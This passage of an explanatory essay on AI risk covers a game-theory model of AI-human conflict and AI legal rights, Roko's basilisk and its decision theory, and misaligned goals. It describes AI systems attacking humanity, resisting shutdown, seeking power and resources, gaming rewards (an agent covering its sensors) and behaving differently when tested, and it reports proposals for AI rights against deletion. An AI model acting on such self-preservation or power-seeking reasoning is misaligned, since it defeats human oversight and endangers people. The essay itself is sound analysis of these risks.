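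The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. They reflect the assumptions that a successful attacker takes what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of what is at stake, that attacking is better than defending, and that a war between two attackers is the most destructive outcome. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible, such as when a mutual attack would leave each side worse off than surrendering. An AI that expected humans to attack would then do better to give in. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

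A threat to punish the AI would not change its choice, because it already expects humans to shut it down if they can. Kindness alone would not change it either, because the AI's payoff in the table for attacking is 5,000 even if humans decide to leave it in peace. This is a serious problem for the popular moral that people will be safe if they treat their machines well.

### Why trade might keep the peace

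One possible remedy is to give AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans could still make the AI work mostly for them, but would have to treat it somewhat better. If the AI obeyed, its payoff would be 1,500 and the humans' would be 3,500. The AI would then prefer obeying to attacking, which would get it 1,000, and humans would prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000.

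That arrangement is fragile. If a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans must give the AI more than 1,000 of this to make obedience attractive, which leaves them with less than 2,999. They would then do better to leave the AI alone, and the AI would do better to attack them. Even when the payoffs do support the arrangement, humans lose whatever the AI gains, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep their promise.

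As a remedy, Salib and Goldstein favour giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use for its own goals. If either side cheated, the other could go to court. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless by comparison, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

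Trade changes the result because it can continue, whereas a war of this kind happens only once. In the model, each honest exchange earns both sides 3. After 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack. The payoffs then look like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
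| **AI trades** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | Both more than 5,000 |

With enforceable rights, an AI that expects humans to trade does best by trading, but one that expects them to attack still does best by attacking. The rights therefore make peace possible without guaranteeing it, and much depends on trust. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak and people could exploit them, because giving up that advantage would show that people mean to cooperate. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an online essay that discusses their proposal, admits that giving AIs legal rights in response to signs of misalignment appears risky.

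The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from relations between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the idea that trade reduces conflict, but people share needs and moral instincts that an AI may lack, and none of these groups could copy itself or work without rest.

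### Where the bargain breaks down

The model treats each future trade as worth as much as a trade today. Salib and Goldstein say that without this simplification, more trades would generally be needed, but this is true only up to a point. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less to the AI than the one before, an endless series of trades that starts at 3 adds up to only 3,000, so attacking for 5,000 is better. A one-in-a-thousand chance at each trade that humans will attack and leave the AI with nothing further has the same effect. With billions of trades, the loss per trade could be small enough for the argument to hold, but an AI that was impatient or distrusted people might still prefer war.

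Humans might also break the peace. Zero One, the machine country in "The Second Renaissance", already has property and foreign trade, and human governments attack it because it is doing so well. Salib and Goldstein call it a "Thucydides Trap" when a strong party attacks a rising one while it still can. They think trade avoids the trap because it benefits both sides. Yet they include the First World War among the wars the trap may have caused, and that war broke out between countries that traded heavily with each other. Trade that benefits both sides may not reassure the side that is losing its lead.

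The hardest case is an AI so powerful that it could defeat humanity with little risk to itself. Such an AI might also gain little from trading with humans. Salib and Goldstein concede that giving it rights would make no difference, because humanity would die either way.

They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point. In their example, each side has an even chance of winning and the fighting destroys 20 per cent of all resources, so each can expect 40 per cent from a war. Both would accept any peaceful division that gave them more. But the terms get worse for people as the AI gets stronger. If it had a 99 per cent chance of winning and war destroyed only 1 per cent of resources, it could expect about 98 per cent from fighting. A deal would still be possible, but people could keep at most about 2 per cent. That might be plenty in a world that AI had made enormously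 rich, though people would have little say over the rest.

The gains from trade depend on comparative advantage, which also gave Ana her job in the letter-writing example. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it might hire people to maintain its servers, since people don't need advanced chips to live and can accept payment in something else. If it is short of electricity, which people also need, it does better to seize the power stations. Even an AI that is short of chips may gain little from hiring people. Ana saved her employer only 10 cents an hour when compute was cheap, and an AI that gained so little from people would not lose much by getting rid of them.

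Rights could also help an AI become that powerful. A moderately powerful system might trade peacefully, grow rich, and spend the money on improving itself until it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein propose legal limits on self-improvement and on buying weapons or political influence, with penalties scaled to the power a violation would bring. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that an AI would lose something valuable even if it won. These measures might work on an AI that still feared the courts, but the more an AI gained by evading them, the more urgent and difficult it would be to catch.

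*Against Coercion* (2026) is more optimistic about superintelligence. It proposes giving AI systems an inalienable right to own their weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the computing resources they run on. It argues that they would remain loyal partly because a legal order would also protect them from each other. This is a useful reply to the claim that a superintelligence would need nothing from the law, at least if several exist with similar power. But they could protect one another's property without protecting people's, just as human societies have often had reliable courts for slave owners and none for slaves.

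### Do safety measures mistreat AI?

*Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (Long, Sebo and Sims, 2025) examines a related problem. Developers deceive AI systems in tests, watch what they do, restrict their behaviour and retrain them when the results are bad. Doing the same to a person would usually be wrong. According to MINT, the sharpest contribution of recent work on AI welfare is to identify this tension between keeping people safe and treating AI well.

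Moret (2025), in *AI Welfare Risks*, argues that AI systems may soon have interests, and that restricting their behaviour could harm them. Training them with reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses and discourages others, could also harm them. He says that protecting their welfare is partly in tension with safety. *AI alignment versus AI ethical treatment* (2025) observes that the obvious way to avoid this tension is to create no systems that deserve moral consideration, but doubts that this is realistic.

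Others think the conflict is exaggerated. *Understand, align, cooperate* accepts that some tensions are real, but argues that many of the best ways to protect AI systems would also protect people. It warns that focusing on the trade-offs could become self-fulfilling if it leads people to overlook these measures. In a podcast quoted in *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, the researcher Carl Shulman questions the idea that human control and AI takeover are symmetrical dangers. The post interprets him as arguing that a takeover could be even worse for AI welfare. A system that seized power to pursue its own goals would have no particular reason to treat other AIs kindly.

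People disagree more sharply about legal rights. MINT notes that some American states have already moved to ban AI personhood. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes a compromise: AI systems would have rights, but people could still switch them off after due process. That might be fair to the AI, but in the terms of Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI that is shut down after a fair hearing still ends up with nothing. Due process would reduce its reason to attack only if it expected to win the hearing by behaving well.

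How badly people treat an AI is therefore not a reliable guide to the risk of conflict. Switching off an AI painlessly may cause it little or no suffering, but if it still has goals to pursue, it has a strong reason to resist. An AI that suffered constantly but had no wish to stay switched on might never resist, so people could feel safe from it while treating it terribly.

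## Punishment by a future superintelligence

In the thought experiment known as Roko's basilisk, a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. Unlike AM, it bears no grudge. It punishes them so that people in its past, foreseeing this, will work harder to bring it about. Roko posted the idea in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI. The basilisk is a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, and the argument was named after it because just reading it supposedly put the reader at risk.

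### What Roko wrote and how Yudkowsky replied

Roko was writing for people who worried about existential risk, some of whom gave money to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile but detailed account, says that on 22 July he described the strain on these donors, some of whose partners had threatened to leave them for giving too much away. The next day he posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", which suggested that a future superintelligence might punish them for giving too little.

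LessWrong's own history of the affair, *Roko's basilisk*, quotes the central passage. Roko wrote that even if the arrival of superintelligence went well, the resulting AI might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about existential risks but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. The future could then be delightful for people who had ignored the problem and "a living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to help. He was describing an AI that would follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, had proposed this as a goal for a safe superintelligence.

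The trick in the title was Roko's suggestion that donors could keep their side of the bargain for the price of a lottery ticket, if they firmly resolved to give away any winnings. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of the universe, so a donor who bought a ticket would win in some branch and give the money away there.

Roko did not want people to give in to the AI. In the comments, he said that the danger was a reason to change Yudkowsky's proposal so that the AI couldn't threaten people who were trying to reduce existential risk. Many later versions instead present the basilisk as a reason to help build AI.

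Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot and told him, in capital letters, not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail him, because only such thinking could give them a motive to do it. Within four hours, Yudkowsky had deleted the post and its comments, and he then banned the subject. He said he wanted to spare people nightmares and avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive for blackmail, though he doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger. The ban lasted until October 2015.

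In later comments on Reddit, Yudkowsky said he had been foolish to shout and called the deletion "a huge mistake". He said he had been shocked that Roko, who thought he had found an idea that would get its readers tortured, had promptly published it. Yudkowsky said he had never believed Roko's version, but feared that somebody might repair it and thought nobody would benefit from reading about it.

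This explanation fits his 2010 comment only in part. He wrote then that Roko had potentially given superintelligences an increased motive to do "extremely evil things", and he didn't distinguish Roko's version from possible improvements on it, so readers could reasonably conclude that he took Roko's version seriously. But he also wrote in the same comment that the obvious answer was to ignore all such blackmail, so even then he didn't think a sensible person had to obey.

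### How many people were frightened

The ban removed most of the counterarguments along with the post, so outsiders had to guess what LessWrong's users believed. According to LessWrong, commenters generally rejected Roko's reasoning from the start, and writers who describe a frightened community cite little evidence beyond the ban. Gwern, a long-standing user, thought only a few people took the basilisk very seriously.

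The idea distressed some people. Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute had suffered terrible nightmares over it. Yudkowsky wrote in his deletion notice that the post had done "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". RationalWiki's editors say that worried readers emailed them for help because LessWrong wouldn't discuss the subject. None of these accounts includes a total number of people affected.

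In 2016, 1,606 current and former readers of LessWrong answered a survey question about whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk. Of these, 1,275 (79.4 per cent) said no, 142 (8.8 per cent) said yes, and 189 (11.8 per cent) said yes, but only because they worried about everything. The respondents chose to take part, and they answered six years after the post, when the press had already made the idea famous. The survey therefore can't show how readers felt in 2010, but only about a fifth of respondents reported any anxiety, which falls far short of mass panic.

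Careless retelling made the evidence look stronger than it was. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* attributes the sentence about nightmares to Yudkowsky, who was quoting Roko before replying to him. This made a second-hand report by the idea's author look like testimony from LessWrong's founder. In June 2014, a MetaFilter discussion, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014), opened with a sentence about "serious psychological distress" that also appears in RationalWiki's article, so the two pages count as only one piece of evidence.

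### The argument step by step

The threat requires a superintelligence that cares about humanity but is willing to torture people. Yudkowsky said that if he expected a particular design to torture those who hadn't helped, he would build a different AI. Developers who foresaw the punishment would have a strong reason not to create the punisher, which is the conclusion Roko wanted them to draw.

The superintelligence must also be able to reach the people it wants to punish. It could punish the living directly, but it would have to recreate the dead, presumably as computer simulations. RationalWiki objects that the information needed for an accurate copy would no longer exist. It adds that the threat is meaningless to anyone who doesn't regard a copy as the same person. Such a person might still pay to stop the torture of a stranger, so the threat would not be meaningless. But it would be much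 weaker, since few people give away all their spare income for strangers.

The superintelligence punishes people because it wants to have been built sooner. More than 150,000 people die every day, and an AI that could have saved them might regard each day of delay as a disaster. This explains why the punisher is supposed to be kind. But a kind AI would also care about the suffering it caused, and Yudkowsky denied that an AI that used torture could be called friendly. A kind AI would also want its builders to be careful, because people frightened into rushing might create a misaligned system instead, and the kind one would never exist.

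It is also unclear whom such an AI should hold responsible. The novelist Charles Stross points out that if a superintelligence develops from a simpler system through repeated improvements, people today have only a remote influence on it. He compares blaming them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee her descendant.

People must then predict the threat well enough for it to change what they do. LessWrong explains this with two agents, Alice and Bob. Bob is a program that nobody has run yet, and it will do things Alice hates unless she leaves it a large sum of money. Alice has read Bob's code and is certain that someone will run it, so the threat can affect her before Bob runs. Nobody has read the code of a future superintelligence, and imagining one that would punish people is no evidence that a real one would.

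Even if all this is true, the argument also requires that the superintelligence would carry out its threat and that no other possible AI makes an opposite threat that cancels it. Most of the debate concerns these two conditions.

### How a threat could affect the past

Making a threat and carrying it out are separate decisions. A father might threaten to cancel the family holiday if his children break a window. Once the window is broken, cancelling the holiday won't mend it, and he wants to go too. He may still cancel it so that they believe his next threat. The superintelligence has no such reason to carry out its threat, because the threat concerns its own creation, which has already happened.

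Under causal decision theory, the most widely held theory of rational choice, an agent should choose the action with the best effects. A superintelligence that followed this theory would not punish people for having failed to help it, because hurting them would use up resources without changing what they did.

Roko relied on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a rival to causal decision theory. LessWrong introduces it with a prisoner's dilemma like the one between humans and AI in Salib and Goldstein's model. Each player does better by defecting (attacking, in their model), whatever the other does. But if the other player is an exact copy who will reason in the same way, either both cooperate and get $10 each or both defect and get $1 each, so cooperating looks better. Causal decision theory still recommends defecting, because neither player's choice causes the other's. Timeless decision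 theory recommends cooperating, because it treats the two choices as results of the same reasoning.

These questions also arise outside discussions of the basilisk. Oesterheld, for example, considers whether people should take account of the values of distant civilisations they will never meet, on the grounds that similar reasoners there might do the same for them.

Newcomb's problem is closer to Roko's case, because one agent acts on a prediction of what another will do later. A very accurate predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed one. You may take both or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to leave the $1,000, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Under causal decision theory, you should take both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Under timeless decision theory,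 you should take only the closed box, because people who reason that way find the $1 million.

In Roko's version of Newcomb's problem, the human is the predictor and the superintelligence chooses between the boxes. Punishing people is like leaving the $1,000 because the chooser gives something up and benefits only if someone earlier predicted the choice and acted on that prediction. Punishment can benefit a superintelligence in this way only if the human's prediction depends on what the superintelligence will actually do.

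Suppose a person's help is worth 100 units to the AI and punishing that person uses up 1 unit. If being the kind of AI that punishes raises the chance of getting help by 10 percentage points, the AI gains 10 units on average, more than the 1 it loses by punishing. If the person would make the same guess about the AI whatever it was like, the AI gains nothing by punishing and still loses 1. People who worry about the basilisk are in the second position, because they are reacting to an internet story that would be the same even if every future superintelligence were harmless.

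For the same reason, an AI would do best to let people believe in the punishment and never carry it out. Yudkowsky made this point in 2014, arguing that a person would need very detailed knowledge of the AI to rule out a bluff, and that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried. This objection is better than the simpler one that the future can't affect the past, because it holds even if timeless decision theory is correct.

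### Refusing to be threatened

There is also no reason to threaten someone who would never give in. Suppose a superintelligence threatens 100 people, each person's help is worth 10 units of resources to it, and each punishment uses 1 unit. If 20 people give in, it gains 200 units and uses 80 to punish the rest. If nobody gives in, it uses 100 units and gains nothing, so it would have done better not to threaten anyone. With these numbers, the threat leaves it better off only if at least ten people give in.

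This example also shows a gap in the objection, because one person's refusal makes little difference if twenty others comply and the AI can't predict who will refuse. RationalWiki replies that an AI unable to predict a person's refusal also couldn't simulate that person accurately enough to punish them. This is true of people who have died, but the AI could punish living people without simulating them. An AI that could predict who would refuse would threaten only those who would comply, and so would have nobody to punish.

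Yudkowsky has described a similar policy for bargaining. Two people have $10 to divide, and one demands $6, threatening to leave both with nothing if the other refuses. If the other accepts with a probability of slightly less than five in six, the bully can expect slightly less than $5, which is worse than asking for a fair half. The person receiving the demand can therefore discourage bullying without refusing every time. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky wasn't discussing the basilisk here, and nobody has proved which formal theories of choice can resist blackmail.

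A frightened person may not be able to keep to such a policy. *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post, takes this possibility seriously and warns that reading on while anxious "risks instantiating its object". Fear could make some people comply, but it wouldn't give them the detailed knowledge they need to tell a real threat from a bluff. People also don't have to follow a decision theory to a conclusion they find intolerable. RationalWiki's advice to worried readers includes talking to a therapist, which is sensible because someone can know a fear is unreasonable and still feel it.

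### Rival threats and Pascal's wager

The basilisk is only one of many imaginable AIs, and others might punish people who helped build them. A superintelligence might resent having been created, as AM does in Ellison's story. It might also punish people who rushed its development, or those who gave in to blackmail, to discourage future blackmailers.

Suppose there are two possible punishers. AI A punishes people who didn't help to build it, and AI B punishes people who did. Helping costs 10 units of well-being, and either punishment costs 1,000,000. These numbers are invented:

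| | A comes to exist | B comes to exist | Neither exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Help** | −10 | −1,000,010 | −10 |
| **Don't help** | −1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

If A, which punishes people who don't help, were the only possibility and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of existing, not helping would carry an expected loss of 1,000. Helping would mean a loss of only 10, so it would be the obvious choice. If B, which punishes people who do help, is equally likely, the expected loss is 1,010 for helping and 1,000 for not helping. The two threats cancel, so helping is worse by 10.

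A and B cancel out only if they are almost equally likely. If A were more likely than B by just over one in 100,000, helping would be the better choice again, and with a larger imagined punishment an even smaller difference would be enough. Somebody who fears the basilisk might argue that A is more likely because an AI has an obvious reason to want to exist. But A must also expect people to predict its behaviour and be willing to punish them when it is too late to affect their choices, and nobody can estimate the chance of that to within one in 100,000.

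Roko's AI punishes people for doing too little to save the world, but at least one person has described the opposite fear. According to a 2025 report in *The New York Times*, Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a group known as the Zizians, wrote that she came to believe unfriendly AIs would torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world.

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal used the same reasoning in his wager about God. He argued that living as a believer is wise even if God's existence is uncertain, because a believer gives up only something finite for a possible infinite reward. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods, including some who might punish people for believing out of self-interest. In 2020 Roko compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager and said that the basilisk fails for the same reason.

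The basilisk is weaker than Pascal's wager in one respect. Pascal's God exists or doesn't, whatever people bet, but a superintelligence can exist only if people build it or its predecessors. If everyone refused, no superintelligence would exist to carry out the threat. One person can't make everyone refuse, but the possibility gives people who fear the basilisk a reason to oppose building it.

Both arguments make up for a low probability with an enormous penalty. If each of the six conditions for the basilisk had an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the probability of all six being true would be one in 64. Several deserve much lower odds than even. Multiplying a tiny probability by an unlimited amount of torture can still produce an alarming number, but the same is true for any invented threat, including the opposite threat.

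### A machine in the place of God

RationalWiki suggests that readers will follow the argument more easily if they replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and the imagined bargaining with "prayer". In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci argued that popular books by Moravec and other AI enthusiasts have the same structure as ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, people feel trapped in weak bodies and a flawed world, but a great transformation is coming, after which they will live in a better world in new bodies. Moravec's hope that minds would leave biology behind fits this pattern closely.

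The anthropologist Beth Singler applies the idea of implicit religion to the basilisk in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018). Implicit religion means commitments that take a religious form even when the people who hold them wouldn't call them religious. Roko's story has an all-powerful judge who knows what people did in life, demands sacrifices, and punishes those who knew the truth but gave too little. People who never heard of the judge are safe, which recalls the old theological question of what happens to those who never had the chance to believe.

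This resemblance may explain why the idea grips people who can't follow the decision theory. It doesn't prove that anyone borrowed the idea from religion, since almost any story about a powerful being that judges people has some of these features. Singler's references include Yudkowsky's comments on forums, a transcript of a question-and-answer session, and a screenshot of his reply to Roko. These are good evidence of how prominent members of the community talked, but not of what ordinary readers believed.

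A prediction can follow a religious pattern and still be true. Whether AI will cure diseases or kill everyone depends on what engineers build and how the systems behave. The religious readings are more useful against the basilisk, because no engineering evidence supports it and it depends almost entirely on the reader's willingness to imagine a future AI judging them.

### From a deleted post to an insult

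While the ban was in force, RationalWiki was the main source of information about the basilisk. In July 2014 the magazine *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". David Auerbach, who wrote the article, said that the basilisk was dangerous only to people who accepted a whole set of unusual premises, but he claimed that some LessWrong members did. Four months later the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned it in a joke about an AI in a box. LessWrong's users expected many curious visitors, and in the thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment* several of them criticised Yudkowsky for having made the idea famous by suppressing it.

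The basilisk then became a cultural reference that people could understand without knowing decision theory. The musician Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 music video. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* recounts how she later met Musk through the reference. In the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer decides to work on an AI because machines that take power will punish those who didn't help them. By then the popular version had reversed Roko's conclusion. In *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama?* (2022), a LessWrong user complains that somebody asks for an explanation about once a year.

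Critics of the AI industry have since used Roko's basilisk to discredit people who warn about AI. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post attacking the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls the basilisk an "unhinged" belief and links it to Yudkowsky, one of the book's authors, because it was posted on his website and he banned discussion of it. But Yudkowsky rejected Roko's argument, and the case that misaligned AI could kill people doesn't require a machine that punishes anyone.

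In *What If We Could Have A Future?* (Defector, September 2026), the journalist Albert Burneko instead treats the basilisk as a model of how AI companies think. He wrote it after two engineers at the AI company Anthropic posted that AI might kill everyone, one of them putting the chance within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Burneko asks why people who believe this keep building AI, and answers that they want the public to accept AI as inevitable and argue only about how to build it. He writes that the basilisk works by the same trick, persuading people to treat an imagined future as settled and give up their power to choose another.

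The threat in the popular version of the basilisk has force only if people assume that somebody will build the superintelligence anyway, and this assumption can help bring that about. Engineers who believe that others will go ahead have a reason to carry on, even if all of them would prefer to stop.

Burneko's evidence about the industry is weaker. He infers what most of its alarmed engineers want from their decision to stay in their jobs, but some may stay because they think they can make the work safer, and one of the two engineers he discusses had resigned. Estimating a 10 per cent chance of extinction is also different from calling it inevitable. Burneko mentions marketing as another possible motive, though companies could profit from such warnings whether or not the people making them believed them.

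### Saying please to a chatbot

Many people joke that they are polite to chatbots so that the machines will spare them later. This is an everyday version of the basilisk that avoids most of its difficulties. A future AI wouldn't need to recreate anyone's past, because companies may keep records of conversations. Saying "please" also takes almost no effort, so people lose very little if they do it for no good reason. But nobody knows whether a future AI would care, or what it would prefer. An AI that disliked insincerity might think worse of people who had been polite only to save themselves.

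Future, a publisher of technology magazines and websites, surveyed 510 people in the United States and 518 in Britain about politeness to AI in December 2024. Its websites reported that 12 per cent of respondents were polite in case of a robot uprising. Government Technology's *How many people are polite to AI* described this as 12 per cent of polite users in the United States. It said another 82 per cent of these users were polite because it was nice, which leaves 6 per cent unexplained.

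About 12 per cent of AI users in the United States and Britain are polite to AI because of a possible uprising, according to figures from the publisher Future. *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, on Future's site TechRadar, reports that 67 per cent of AI users in the United States were polite, and that 18 per cent of those polite users gave the uprising as their reason. In Britain, the figures were 71 and 17 per cent. Multiplying each pair gives the 12 per cent. *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants*, on Future's site Tom's Guide, also reports that 12 per cent are polite because of an uprising, along with 55 per cent who are simply polite, 20 per cent who prefer to be brief, and 13 per cent who see no point in manners. These four figures add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that they are all shares of AI users.

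The 12 per cent is a share of AI users, not of polite users or of everyone surveyed. Only 51 per cent of American and 45 per cent of British respondents used AI, so about 60 people, or roughly 6 per cent of the whole sample, gave the answer about an uprising.

Tom's Guide also reports that the share giving the uprising answer fell from 18 per cent in the previous poll. The fall may not be real, because the figures in Tom's Guide and TechRadar are inconsistent about that poll. Those in Tom's Guide imply that 67 per cent of users were polite then, while those in TechRadar imply about 64 per cent in the United States and 60 per cent in Britain.

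Talker Research found a larger number in June 2024, when 39 per cent of 2,000 Americans said that our past behaviour towards AI would one day "be taken into account somehow". The statement doesn't mention punishment, so someone could agree because they expected a company to use their chat history, or because they thought a future AI would reward kindness. The respondents had signed up to take online surveys for small payments, and Talker Research didn't weight their answers to match the population. When it asked polite users why they behaved that way, 68 per cent said it was just how they were.

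Both results are hard to interpret because some respondents may have been joking. Tom's Guide describes the uprising answer as tongue-in-cheek, and the published results list only two reasons for being polite, that it is nice or that the robots might rise up. Someone who chose the second answer because it was funny would be counted the same as someone who was seriously worried. People could also have agreed jokingly with Talker Research's vague wording. Neither survey included questions about how likely people thought an uprising was, or whether they had ever spent time or money preparing for one, which would have helped to identify who was worried.

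## Misaligned goals compared with grudges and self-awareness

People who say "please" to a chatbot in case of an uprising are guarding against a machine that remembers how they behaved and cares about it. The technical concern about superintelligence is that a machine indifferent to how people treated it could still do harm, because it is good at pursuing a goal its makers never meant it to have.

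### How a system acquires the wrong goal

Developers often train an AI system by giving it a reward, a number that goes up when the system does well, and adjusting the system so that it earns more. The reward is only a stand-in for what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent whose designers wanted it to water tomatoes and rewarded it for having as few dry tomatoes in view as possible. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head, which left no dry tomatoes in view, and stopped watering. It did this because the bucket was an easy way to earn the reward its designers had specified, not because it was broken or rebellious.

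A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a sensible reward. In another of Thorstad's examples, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to pursue the keys as well as the chests. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain more generally that a reward teaches a system what to do but leaves its reasons largely unknown. For example, a pupil who loves chemistry and one whose parents pay her for good marks may do equally well, and nobody can tell their motives apart until the payments stop.

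Both agents were simple programs, and people could easily see what had gone wrong. A superintelligence might make the same kind of mistake on such a scale that nobody could reverse it. Thorstad quotes a scenario by Stuart Russell in which people ask such a system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it gives everyone on Earth several tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the medical trials.

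### Why a cleverer machine might keep it

A machine clever enough to do what Russell describes would probably also know that nobody wanted it, but it could know this without sharing people's goals. Similarly, a successful swindler understands what his victims want without wanting it too.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its standard form, the orthogonality thesis. He argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and working out how to achieve goals. An agent with an enormous amount of this skill might use all of it to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

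Bostrom draws some support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know everything about human suffering and do nothing about it. The thesis doesn't depend on Hume, because even if beliefs alone could motivate a machine, a strong enough desire for something else could override them. Bostrom also borrows Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

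Some philosophers believe in moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover these truths and become good. Bostrom replies that a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever it takes to understand them fully. Rendall and colleagues add that a machine might recognise moral truths without acting on them.

The thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom himself accepts a few exceptions, such as a brilliant mind that strongly wants to be stupid and so may not stay brilliant for long. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow thinks it fair to object that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random from all possible goals. The thesis removes one reason for confidence, the belief that intelligence brings goodness, but it doesn't show that a bad goal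 is likely.

In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", AM's hatred is a final goal. Intelligence alone gives no reason to expect a machine to have that goal, so anyone who expects a vengeful machine needs some other reason.

### Goals that help with almost any other goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro thought that some of a superintelligence's behaviour was predictable even though its final goals could vary this much. Omohundro (2008) argued that without special precautions, even an apparently harmless chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. A robot whose only goal is to play chess has a reason to stay on, because it can't play when it is switched off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he complained that his nine-year-old nephew could explain this to his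 friends while very smart people still disputed it.

Bostrom calls such aims instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with its other goals. He lists five that he expects most intelligent agents to share: staying in existence, keeping their present final goals, thinking better, improving their technology and gaining resources. An agent can have all five without valuing any for its own sake. It may even have no reason to prevent the destruction of the computer it runs on if a copy with the same goals keeps running elsewhere.

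Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", which Bostrom thinks is misleading because it suggests an inner urge that willpower has to hold back. He points out that most people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of everything else they want, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it.

An agent with a modest final goal can still have ambitious intermediate aims. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to keep rechecking the count, as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do. He concludes that even a machine that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would often have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats. Those threats could include people, and the resources include their bodies.

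### From strange goals to extinction

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares build on these ideas in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what the system is aiming for. Yudkowsky and Soares expect its aims to differ from what its makers intended, and they compare this with evolution. People evolved a taste for sweet food because sugar provides energy, and then they invented sweeteners with no calories. In their view, a superintelligence with similarly unpredictable tastes would have no reason to keep people alive and would win any conflict with them. They want governments to agree to stop anyone from building one.

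Gallow quotes an older line of Yudkowsky's, that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". This supplies a premise that popular stories about disposal usually leave out, that the machine would have to give up resources to leave people alone. Given that premise, it hardly matters whether people are still useful as workers.

Stephen Hawking made the same distinction in 2015, when he said the real risk from AI was competence, not malice. Rendall and colleagues quote his illustration, in which someone running a hydroelectric project floods an anthill with nothing against ants. Like Russell's comparison with gorillas, it shows that a disaster doesn't require hatred, but it doesn't show that indifference is likely.

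The comparison with evolution is also incomplete, because developers can test a partly trained system and correct its mistakes, while no one does this for evolution. But Rendall and colleagues warn that leading AI systems can often detect when people are testing them and sometimes change their behavior in response. The developers' advantage therefore depends on how well their tests work.

The researcher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar case in smaller steps. As Thorstad sets it out, it consists of six claims about the world by 2070:

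1. People can build powerful AI agents at a reasonable cost.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the misaligned agents seek power over people.
5. This grows until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

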